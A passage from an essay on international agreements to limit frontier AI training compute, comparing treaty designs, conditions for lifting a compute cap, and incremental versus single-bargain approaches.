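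A formula can also be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like that would leave the limit almost two years behind. Each automatic cut also brings more and smaller data centres under the rules but gives inspectors no new way to find them.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's draft | Self-updating framework |
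|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | Audits of large models | A ban above 10^24 operations | A starting limit, which could be mild |
| How rules tighten | Institutes lower the threshold or demand a pause | The council changes the limits | The limit falls on a fixed schedule |
| If members disagree | The old threshold probably stays | The ban stays | The limit keeps falling |
| Main weakness | Tests may miss a danger | Governments must accept the most at the start | The schedule may not match progress |

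The self-updating framework seems the best answer to slow diplomacy, as long as an expert body can also tighten the limit in an emergency. But a government that understands the formula will judge the agreement by the strict limits of later years, and may still refuse to sign because of them.

### When should the limits loosen?

Governments may also refuse strict limits if they can't see how the limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used for training, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed, including those on nuclear weapons and ozone, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

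He wants a condition that reflects the level of risk, that everyone can check, that leaves governments enough freedom to accept it, and that has worked before. These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend those years preparing to race on the day the cap ends. Progress in safety research is a much better indicator of the risk, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough.

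A period without accidents is easier to observe. But an opponent of new development could deliberately cause an accident to keep the cap in place, and a good record with restricted systems is weak evidence about more powerful ones. Finke also considers a single international AI project. This would let governments develop AI without racing each other, but they would have to create an unusually powerful organisation. One important state could also keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

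Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large data centre.

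The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention but reverses the order. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to start with research alone, so he would impose limits first and decide later when to relax them. This is a sensible use of gradual reform because the limits stay in place if that decision is delayed.

The plan for the end of the five years is less convincing. The cap would apparently lapse if governments agreed on neither new conditions nor an extension, so the member that likes it least could wait for it to expire. New START had a similar weakness. Keeping the cap until members agree to change it would be safer, since a state with an urgent objection could still use the exit clause.

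### Should governments start small?

The best argument for small steps is that governments can take some of them now. Companies can accept security audits, cloud providers can identify their largest customers, and inspectors can learn to count chips before anyone agrees on a limit. This practice may also make verification cheaper, and in Gan's example, halving the cost of verification makes a pause last about a year longer. Small steps also leave room to correct mistakes, which matters because the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000.

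Even MIRI accepts much of this. Its plan includes a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building and moves to the full agreement as political support grows. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear arms control also developed through separate agreements, and that the 1991 START treaty followed nine years of intermittent talks.

The case for a single bargain is that each part of an AI agreement is weak without the others. A limit on training fails if research keeps reducing the number of chips needed, and a ban on research fails if nobody can see what happens inside secret data centres. Monitoring only new chips leaves out the millions that companies already own. A country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Governments that adopt these measures one at a time might bear the burden of each but get little protection until the last is in place. Meanwhile,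 chips spread and training gets cheaper, which makes the final agreement harder to verify.
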